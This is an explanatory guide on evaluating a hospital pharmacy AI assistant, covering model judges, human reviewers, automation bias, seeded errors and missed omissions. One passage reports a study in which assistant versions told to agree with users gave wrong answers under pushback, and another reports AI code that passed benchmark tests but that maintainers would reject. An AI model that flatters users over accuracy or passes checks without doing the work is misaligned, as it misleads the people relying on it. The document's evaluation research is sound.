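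Twelve bad answers are too few to measure a false pass rate well. Even if a judge catches 30 out of 30 independent bad answers, its false pass rate could be as high as 9.5%, by the same calculation as for rare violations. Collecting 300 bad answers from ordinary use could take years, so the hospital will probably have to make some by altering good answers, for example by citing a passage for the wrong level of kidney function. It should report the judge's results on these separately, since invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

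The pharmacists should grade without seeing the judge's verdicts, and two of them should grade each answer so that the hospital knows how much they disagree. The team can use some of the answers to improve the judge's prompt, but it has to keep the rest for a final test with the prompt frozen. Otherwise it may tune the prompt to the quirks of the test answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* also fixed in advance how it would compare judges with physicians, which prevents a team from choosing whichever measure makes the judge look best afterward.

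The final test should also check whether the judge's verdicts stay the same when they ought to. The team can run the judge several times on the same answers, swap the order of pairs, and add harmless padding to short answers. If the sample is large enough, the team should also compare error rates between languages, wards and kinds of patient. A judge with a stable, known error rate can still be useful, because the hospital can correct the overall pass rate statistically, though it won't know which individual verdicts are wrong. The measured error rates may no longer hold after any change to the judge's model or prompt.

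## Setting up human review and measuring its errors

A model judge's measured error rates depend on the human grades it is compared with. If two pharmacists overlook a dangerous dose and the judge catches it, the comparison counts the judge's verdict as a false fail. The hospital therefore needs to set up its human review carefully and measure how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Choosing and training reviewers

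The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the criterion. A pharmacist who specializes in kidney disease can judge the dose for the patient in the example, while an infection specialist can judge whether any unrestricted antibiotic was suitable. Ward pharmacists can best judge whether the reasons are clear enough to use during a busy shift.

In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) examined 71 studies in which people graded language models' answers. Some studies asked clinicians to rate how understandable or empathetic an answer was, though patients may be better judges of those qualities. In 51 of the 71 studies, all the reviewers were clinicians from a single specialty. Twenty-two studies had only one or two reviewers, so one person's habits could shift the result.

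The next step is to write guidelines that define each score and give an example of it. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. Some studies also reported that reviewers had trouble telling neighboring scores apart.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) includes detailed guidelines for reviewers. The rubric has ten criteria, such as accuracy, safety and completeness. Reviewers rate how far an answer meets each one, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They first imagine what an expert would have answered. They then start at the lowest score and move up only if the answer has no fault that rules out the higher one. The worst fault so determines the score for that criterion, and sound advice elsewhere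 in the answer can't make up for recommending a dangerous dose. Reviewers also write a short note explaining each score.

Imagining the expert's answer is hard. Of the 15 clinicians who tried the tool, eight were only "somewhat confident" that they could do it. The hospital could help by attaching the relevant formulary entry and guideline passages to each case.

Reviewers then need to practice on the same 10 or 20 answers. Each person grades them alone, then the group compares the results and rewrites any unclear guideline. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* describes a similar process in Kenya, where six family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years of practice there, went through the rubric and its clinical purpose, then discussed unclear ratings before the main grading began. Thirteen of the 15 clinicians who used OMNI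 said an introductory meeting with worked examples was helpful, though this doesn't show that it made their grades more accurate. The hospital should leave the practice answers out of its final results.

### Blind and independent grading

Reviewers shouldn't know which system or version wrote an answer, because they may favor the one they expect to be better. Code can remove product names, put all the answers in the same layout and shuffle them.

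Reviewers may still recognize the source of an answer from its style. Cornelisse and colleagues hid the models' names but acknowledged that some outputs might mention them. In one test, they mixed chatbots' answers to health questions with physicians' replies from Reddit. Reviewers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro favorable ratings more than 90% of the time on nine of the ten criteria, while at least 45% of the physicians' ratings were unfavorable on nine. Reviewers could probably guess which answers came from a chatbot, so some of the gap may reflect their opinion of chatbots or of Reddit. The researchers don't treat the Reddit replies as a benchmark of physicians' ability. A hospital can test its own blinding by asking reviewers, after they grade, to guess which version wrote each answer.

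At least two reviewers should grade each answer without seeing each other's grades. If the second reviewer sees the first one's grade, their agreement means little. When the grades differ, a third qualified person reads both explanations and either decides or leads a discussion.

In discussion, people may give in to a senior colleague without changing their minds. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the expert panel that refined their tool, where they took a lack of objections as agreement. The hospital should therefore save both pharmacists' original grades as well as the final one. It needs the originals to calculate kappa and to see which verdicts were close. A judge that accepts an answer both pharmacists rejected has made a clearer mistake than one that accepts an answer they disagreed about.

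### What a disagreement can mean

Even trained clinicians with detailed guidelines often disagree. The 15 clinicians in the OMNI study made 9,600 ratings of 250 outputs across four tasks, including letters between physicians and answers to pharmacy questions. Two reviewers chose the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. After the researchers merged the four scores into "agree" and "disagree", the range rose to 59.3% to 79.6%.

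Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that many of the disagreements were about the strength of a rating rather than its direction. That is probably true, but merging scores raises agreement even between two people choosing at random among the four scores and "not applicable", from 20% to 36%. After the merger, about four in ten comparisons in the task with the least agreement still differed on whether the answer met the criterion or whether the criterion applied.

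To find the cause of a disagreement, the hospital has to ask both reviewers for their reasons. The two invented reviewers from earlier disagreed on 14 of 100 answers. Suppose that in five of these cases, one of them had misread the record and changed the verdict after a second look. These are careless errors, and the adjudicator can correct the final grade. A reviewer who makes most of these errors needs more training, and sessions need to be shorter if most of the errors come at the end of long ones.

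In another six cases, both reviewers had read the answer correctly but understood the rubric differently. For example, one criterion required the answer to "state the monitoring needed". One reviewer accepted "recheck kidney function", while the other also wanted a date. The hospital should rewrite that criterion and have the reviewers grade all 100 answers on it again, because they may have agreed on some of the other answers by chance. It should also decide in advance which criteria apply. In the OMNI study, reviewers marked the criterion on references "not applicable" in more than half of their ratings of letters between physicians.

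In the last three cases, each reviewer understood the other's reasons and still disagreed. One would give the antibiotic immediately, and the other would wait a few hours for a new kidney result. If both choices are defensible, more training would only teach reviewers to hide their disagreement. The hospital should keep both grades, report the answers as disputed and leave them out of the judge's error rates. If it wants all its pharmacists to make the same choice, it needs to set a policy, because a grading rubric can't do that.

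### Automation bias

Two reviewers can also agree because they both trusted the same wrong answer from the system. This tendency to accept what a system proposes is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

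| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The product did not exist, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from a machine.

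Training in AI doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other half scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

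*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that used warnings to counter the bias. In it, 72 physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colored traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital could flag suspicious answers for its reviewers in the same way. But a reviewer who has seen a model's warning can't then give an independent grade for testing a model judge.

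People may also fail to notice that a system has become less reliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a November 2026 study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Because the AI was always wrong in the final stage, they must have rejected its answer more than half the time. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become worse, and only 18 did so when asked directly.

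The heart-sound study also tested a common remedy, having people form their own view before they see the AI's. In the final stage, physicians who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is discouraging for guidelines like OMNI's, in which reviewers are asked to imagine the right answer before grading. However, 38% of participants were still in training, and the final stage deliberately mismatched sounds and images, which may have confused people in ways that a written answer wouldn't.

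Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial at a children's emergency department that compared 59 discharge documents staff had assembled from templates with 58 that a language model had drafted and doctors had checked. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). A doctor who has just seen the child notices an invented finding more easily than a wrong expansion, which can look normal.

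None of the trial's 117 final records contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential. But the model produced only 58 drafts, so the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as 5%.

Reviewers catch far more errors in some settings than in others. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a study of simulated cases in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in GPT-4o's medical information. They did no better when the stakes were higher. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors may be easier to spot because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

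### Users at work and evaluation reviewers

Of the experiments with language models and heart sounds, only the discharge trial observed doctors using a system in their ordinary work. In the others, participants diagnosed test cases with an AI's help, which is still closer to a user's job than to a reviewer's. Cornelisse and colleagues studied evaluation reviewers, but they measured agreement, not missed errors. The size of automation bias in evaluation is therefore uncertain.

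Reviewers have some advantages over users. Their task is to find faults, the rubric lists which faults to look for, and they don't need the answer to finish their own work. Duke Health's *Comment* gives four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. It is easier to provide the time in an evaluation than on a busy ward. A reviewer asked to check every abbreviation against the record would probably catch more than 6 of 22.

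But reviewers also read a fluent answer before settling on their own, and they may become less careful after a long run of good answers. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong output. The hospital should therefore expect reviewers to miss the most errors where checking an answer means reading a long record, especially if junior pharmacists do the grading.

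### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The hospital can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by adding answers with known errors to the sample they grade. Neely recommends this test for any organization that relies on human oversight. A pharmacist who isn't one of the reviewers takes saved answers known to be correct, puts one error in each, such as a wrong unit, and keeps a list of the errors. The reviewers know that the sample contains seeded errors, but not how many or where. The altered answers must stay inside the evaluation so that nobody acts on them.

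If reviewer A catches 26 of 40 seeded errors, the catch rate is 65%. Because 40 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 78%.

A second reviewer, B, also catches 26. If their misses were independent, the chance that both would miss an error is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, so together they would catch about 88%. Misses are seldom independent, because an error that is hard for one pharmacist to see is usually hard for another. The actual counts might look like this:

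| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| A misses | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

Independent reviewers would both have missed about five errors. These two both missed nine, so together they caught 31 of 40, or 78%.

Without the list of seeded errors, the hospital couldn't have discovered this by comparing the reviewers. B caught 21 of the 26 errors that A caught, which suggests that B catches 81% of errors, when the real rate is 65%. The hospital also wouldn't have known about the nine errors that both reviewers missed.

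The 78% also assumes that an answer gets a closer look if either reviewer rejects it. If the hospital failed an answer only when both reviewers rejected it, they would catch 21 of 40, or 53%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. However, acting on either reviewer's rejection flags more good answers. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, and these mistakes are independent, at least one of them will reject almost 10%. Sending split verdicts to an adjudicator limits both problems. The sample should include answers known to be good, so that the hospital can also measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

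Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test on AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Their misses overlapped only partly, so adding reviewers helped considerably. In all seven errors that every system missed, he had deleted information from a paper. The experiment didn't count false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors by raising more objections. It also didn't test human reviewers, but a hospital should still include deletions among its seeded errors and report them separately.

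Awkward wording can make seeded errors easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers, then asked people to rate how natural 50 of them looked. The raters said 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer might notice the poor fit before the error. Pharmacists can make better seeded errors by copying mistakes the assistant has made and rewriting the sentences around them.

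One overall catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. The doctors in the discharge trial caught 24 of 44 errors (55%) across additions and abbreviations combined, but that figure doesn't describe their catch rate for either kind. Measuring each rate separately requires seeding more errors. If a reviewer catches all ten seeded errors of one kind, their true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 26%.

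The hospital can use the catch rate to estimate the total number of bad answers, including those the reviewer missed. Suppose reviewer A grades 1,000 ordinary answers and an adjudicator confirms 13 of the rejections. At a catch rate of 65%, the total is about 13/0.65, or 20. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the total could be from 17 to 26. If real errors are harder to see than the seeded ones, the total is higher still.

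### When the system outperforms its reviewers

Seeding can't measure how reviewers handle errors that nobody at the hospital knows enough to create. This limit matters more as systems outperform the people who grade them. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

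Suppose one of these physicians graded the system's diagnoses on 100 of the hard cases and rejected every diagnosis that differed from their own. The two could both be right on at most 36 cases, so the physician would reject at least 47 of the system's 83 correct diagnoses, a false fail rate of at least 57%. Real reviewers should do better, since it is often easier to recognize a correct diagnosis once someone has explained it than to find it. But a persuasive explanation can also lead them to accept a wrong diagnosis.

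An older trial suggests that people don't always benefit from access to a better answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with those who used only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores of the 50 physicians were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. These scores don't show whether the physicians rejected good advice or never got it because they asked the wrong questions.

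One response is to give reviewers better reference materials. General references may not be enough, since the physicians in Microsoft's study had reference materials and still got only 36% of the hard cases right. A reviewer who has the confirmed diagnosis, or the exact guideline passage for the patient's kidney function, needs to know much less to judge the answer. This works well for test cases with a known solution but not for new patients.

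Later outcomes can supply the correct answer for some real cases. A blood test two days after the first dose may show that the drug level was too high, whatever the reviewer thought at the time. However, patients can get worse on the right dose or recover on the wrong one, so a single outcome proves little. The hospital also sees only the result of the dose the patient received. If the pharmacist changed the assistant's recommendation, nobody learns what would have happened on the recommended dose.

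A panel can combine knowledge that no single reviewer has, for example by adding a kidney specialist and a microbiologist to the pharmacists. It is expensive, so it makes sense mainly for disputed or high-risk answers. It also doesn't help when the system's answer relies on information that no one on the panel has.

Reviewers can also check an answer one claim at a time. A ward pharmacist who couldn't have worked out the whole recommendation can still confirm the patient's weight, the latest kidney result and the dose in the cited passage. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), a study led from a company that sells clinical AI, clinicians labeled 12,999 sentences this way. Overall ratings don't provide the same information. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* had clinicians rate the general quality of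 answers about an eye disease, and it acknowledges that the ratings can't be used to estimate how often the models made things up.

A recommendation can be wrong even when every claim in the answer is correct. Ashoo separates three steps in checking an answer: whether the sources contain what the answer attributes to them, whether the model interpreted them properly, and whether the conclusion follows for this patient. The first step is straightforward, but the last may take nearly as much work as reaching a conclusion from scratch. A hospital can assign the first step to ward pharmacists and save its specialists' time for the other two.

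## Finding omitted facts

Checking an answer claim by claim can't reveal a fact that the answer leaves out. Suppose a doctor orders 750 mg of antibiotic A every 24 hours for another patient, and the pharmacist asks the assistant to summarize the record before approving the order. The summary correctly gives the patient's creatinine clearance as 34 ml a minute this morning and cites the right laboratory result. The coded dose check also passes, because the formulary allows up to 2,000 mg a day at a clearance of 30 or more. But the summary doesn't mention that clearance was 58 two days ago and 46 yesterday. If it keeps falling by 12 a day, it will be 22 tomorrow, and the limit will drop to 500 mg a day.

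A reviewer can check a false statement against the record, but has to know the record well to notice an omission. The reviewer also has to know what decision the summary is for, because every summary leaves out most of the record, and a missing fact is an error only if the decision depends on it. For example, a fall in clearance is crucial for choosing a dose but has little bearing on whether the patient can swallow tablets.

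### How common omissions are

Omissions often outnumber invented facts in summaries by language models. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

Asgari and colleagues' *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (*npj Digital Medicine*, May 2025) provides a larger count. It covers 450 notes on medical consultations, nearly all written by GPT-4, from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

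| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

The two percentages have different denominators, which hides most of the difference in frequency. Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note. The study emphasizes that a hallucination was more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions still made up 77% of all major errors. The 3.45% figure is also not the share of necessary facts that the notes left out, because a transcript includes small talk that belongs in no note.

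All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline prompts came from the company's own product. In one series of experiments, rewriting the prompts cut major omissions from 61 to zero. However, the final version produced only 25 notes, so by the earlier calculation for rare violations, up to 11% of its notes could still contain a major omission. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

Newer models have the same weakness when they give advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools, some of them from 2026, on 100 cases adapted from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and on ten variants of each. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, meaning that the answer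 failed to recommend an action it should have, such as a blood test.

These figures are based on the assumption that a doctor would treat the advice as complete. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also involved counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder.

### Listing the facts first

Reviewers can make omissions easier to find by writing down what the summary should contain before they read it:

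1. Read the order and the pharmacist's question, then the parts of the record that the pharmacist's role permits.
2. List each fact that the decision needs and where it appears in the record.
3. Grade the harm that could follow if the summary left that fact out.
4. Open the summary and mark each fact as present, partly present or missing.
5. Reconsider the grade of each gap in light of the rest of the summary.

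The reviewer reads only the records that a ward pharmacist is authorized to see. If the reviewer also read the psychotherapy notes, the list could include facts that the assistant must not reveal to the pharmacist, and the reviewer would penalize the assistant for obeying the authorization rules. The reviewer has to write the list before reading the summary because a fluent summary makes its selection of facts look complete.

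The list should also come from the record itself, not from a colleague's summary of it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study from the evaluation company Composo, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 reference notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the collection with a published breakdown, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

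For the order of antibiotic A, a reviewer might list these 12 facts:

| Fact | Harm if missing | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Critical | Yes |
| Creatinine clearance this morning | Critical | Yes |
| Fall in clearance from 58 to 34 in two days | Critical | No |
| Bacterium causing the infection | Moderate | Yes |
| Test showing that antibiotic A works against it | Moderate | Yes |
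| Doses already given | Moderate | Yes |
| Blood thinner among current medicines | Moderate | Yes |
| Liver test results | Moderate | Yes |
| Weight | Minor | Yes |
| Age | Minor | Yes |
| Ability to swallow tablets | Minor | Yes |
| Planned end of treatment | Minor | Yes |

The summary contains 11 of the 12 facts, so its recall is 92%. Recall would also be 92% if the summary had left out only the patient's age, which the pharmacist can see on the order. A version of the assistant that always omits the age would get the same score as one that always omits the fall in clearance.

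Weighting the facts separates the two versions. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, so the 12 facts add up to 3 × 24 + 5 × 8 + 4 × 1 = 116. A summary that omits the fall in clearance scores 92/116, or 79%, and one that omits the age scores 115/116, or 99%. But a summary that omits three moderate facts also scores 79%, so a reader can't tell from the score which facts are missing. The weights also don't measure harm, since Wu and colleagues chose them to keep the ranking of models stable.

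A simpler rule is to fail any summary that lacks a critical fact. Fox and colleagues compared such a rule with a cutoff on average coverage, using a model's verdicts on whether each fact appeared in a clinical note. Removing a fact lowered average coverage only from 95.3% to 92.9%, because it was one of about 38. The cutoff caught 7.6% of the flawed notes. Failing every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same 2.1% rate of false alarms.

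### Grading the possible harm

Such a rule depends on consistent grading, which needs written definitions. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts without definitions, agreement was low (kappa = 0.18). Another pair, using a written rubric, reached 0.66. The second pair graded a larger set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

The framework by Asgari and colleagues combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Severity depends partly on how many patients an error affects, so the death of one patient ranks a level below the deaths of several. By that standard, omitting the kidney trend for every patient is a more serious error than omitting it once.

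Averages can hide dangerous omissions here too. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a few could have been dangerous. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in each scenario from 0 to 4, and GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios and 4 on another. Few studies of medical summaries assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

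### Whether models notice missing text

A hospital would like a model judge to find the gaps without a list, but the evidence is mostly discouraging. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, although an ordinary program that compares two files would have found every missing line. Three of the models also looked for added lines in the poems and code, and each scored at least 86%.

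Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to other words in the text, because a gap contains no words to attend to. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, which supports this explanation. An evaluator can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may do much better on this test.

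Fox and colleagues tried a harder version with clinical notes, where a judge can't just match lines because a note paraphrases the conversation. They made flawed copies of complete notes by removing one fact, or by adding or altering something. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the complete one, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of a judge, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

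Telling the judge to look for missing information didn't solve the problem, and neither did combining eight verdicts or having a program rewrite the prompt. These judges answered without step-by-step reasoning. Letting one reason first raised its score on omissions from 57% to 67%, still well below its score on added content.

Changing the task helped more. In one method, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another model graded their importance, and a judge then looked for each fact in the note. In the other, the judge listed the facts and checked the note for them in response to a single prompt, with room to reason.

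| Method | Notes with an omission caught | Notes with a critical omission caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods therefore missed most of the flawed notes. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, roughly a tenth of the cost of the separate steps, but it returns only a score. The separate steps identify the missing fact, so a pharmacist can check it in seconds. Composo has a commercial interest in better judges, and most of the results come from one family of models. A judge from a second family did better with a plain prompt and caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms.

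People also miss omissions, but apparently no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. A list would plausibly help human reviewers as it helped the models, but Fox and colleagues didn't test this.

### Where model judges do better

In the Rwandan study, by contrast, Williams and colleagues found that model judges were better at identifying important information an answer had left out than at identifying irrelevant information it had included. Every judge except GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians on irrelevant content, but the scores for omissions showed no such pattern.

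This conflicts with Composo's results less than it appears to. Fox and colleagues compared omissions with content that was wrong or unsupported, whereas irrelevant content may be true. Both studies would fit a judge that is good at spotting false statements, worse at spotting omissions and worst at spotting irrelevant content. Williams and colleagues also measured how close the judges' scores were to the clinicians', not whether the judges found particular facts known to be missing.

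The kind of omission may also matter. A judge can detect from general medical training that advice about a feverish baby leaves out danger signs, but it needs the record to detect a missing fact about one patient, such as a clearance of 58 two days ago. If this explains the difference, the hospital could rely on a judge more for finding missing standard advice than for finding missing facts about a patient. Neither study tested this explanation.

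Model judges seem most dependable when experts have already listed what to look for. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring method called CLEAR and applies it to 11 professional tasks, such as summarizing legal cases and writing clinical notes. Each task has a checklist that experts wrote or that the researchers developed from an established protocol. The checklist for legal summaries has 26 items, including the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought. For each item, one model extracts the relevant information from the output, and another compares it with the same item in an expert's reference answer. Recall is the share of items for which the output contains the information in the reference.

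This comparison is stricter than looking for a mention of each topic. The outputs touched on more than 67% of the required items, but the best model's average F1 was only 26.8%. In the pharmacy example, "kidney function is reduced" mentions the right topic but omits that kidney function is falling.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely when they scored CLEAR's checklists, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks. But the Rwandan study showed that model judges can agree with one another and still differ from people. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared their grader with physicians. The grader looked for actions from a list that physicians had checked and rated, and its average kappa with three physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between the physicians. HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, had similar results.

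### Deciding what belongs on the list

Writing a good list takes time. The checklist for legal summaries took experts more than 10 hours. A hospital can save time by writing a reusable template for each common decision, such as choosing an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease. The reviewer then adds whatever is unusual about the patient to the template.

Software can suggest items for the list. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record clinicians would include in their summaries. The system picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences from a new record, and a judge checks whether an AI-written summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed 250 suspected omissions, the top ten from each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141, but both confirmed only 71. A single reviewer's list therefore depends partly on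 personal judgment, so it makes sense for two pharmacists to draft lists separately and discuss the differences.

The 141 confirmed omissions don't show how many the system missed. Finding out would have meant reading about 580 sentences for each admission, which Lin and colleagues didn't have the resources to do. A system trained on past summaries may also learn their faults. If the hospital's doctors have usually recorded only the latest kidney result, the system will probably rank earlier results as unimportant.

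Checking for more facts isn't always safer. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule from critical facts to moderately important ones, the rule caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also failed 35.7% of the complete notes. Someone has to decide which facts a pharmacist can do without, and that depends on how the ward works. For example, omitting a patient's weight from the note matters less if the ordering screen always displays it.

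Even a careful list can leave out the most important fact. In the invented patient's record, a nurse's note might mention that his daughter has been bringing him ibuprofen, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys. It isn't on his medicines list, and the template would have no line for drugs relatives bring in. A pharmacist who wonders why his clearance is falling may search the notes and find it. The reviewer should add the ibuprofen to the list for this case and regrade every saved summary of it. The hospital could also add "medicines from outside the hospital" to the template so a judge can check for them in later cases.

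## Judging whether the answer helps with the task

An answer can contain every fact on the reviewer's list and still not help the pharmacist. She may already have known those facts, or the answer may take longer to read than the guideline. People can mean any of four things when they call an answer "useful", and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Meaning | How to measure it | What remains unknown |
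|---|---|---|
| Someone likes the answer | Users or reviewers rate it | Whether it is right, and whether it changes anyone's decision |
| An expert would accept it as finished work | Experts accept or reject it without knowing who wrote it | Whether it saves the user time or prevents a mistake |
| The user decides better or faster with it | Users handle similar cases with and without the tool | Whether better decisions lead to better results |
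| The outcome improves | A randomized trial follows what happens afterward | Why the tool worked or failed |

The designs become more expensive further down the table, so most teams stop at ratings.

### Ratings

People may give a low rating to an assistant that disagrees with them, even if it is more accurate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of an assistant built on GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, two others were told to agree with the user to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. When a user repeatedly disputed its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

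In two further studies with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used its feedback to revise emails. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Another model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly.

These participants rated the most accurate version lowest, but they were rating its answers to policy questions, which had no right answer, rather than its factual answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. A pharmacy assistant could also get lower ratings for telling a pharmacist that her planned dose is too high.

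### Work that an expert would accept

Asking experts whether they would accept a piece of work is a stricter test than asking whether they like it, because accepting it is the decision they would face in practice. The best-measured example is a study METR published in March 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark with the faulty tests described earlier. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

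The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline for noise in their decisions and divided the AI agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A hospital that asks pharmacists to accept or reject the assistant's answers also needs to have them review answers written by good pharmacists, so that it doesn't blame the assistant for its reviewers' inconsistency.

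The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes did not fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and others worked but were badly written, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the change after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and worked without some of their usual automated checks. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half may be far off for current agents.

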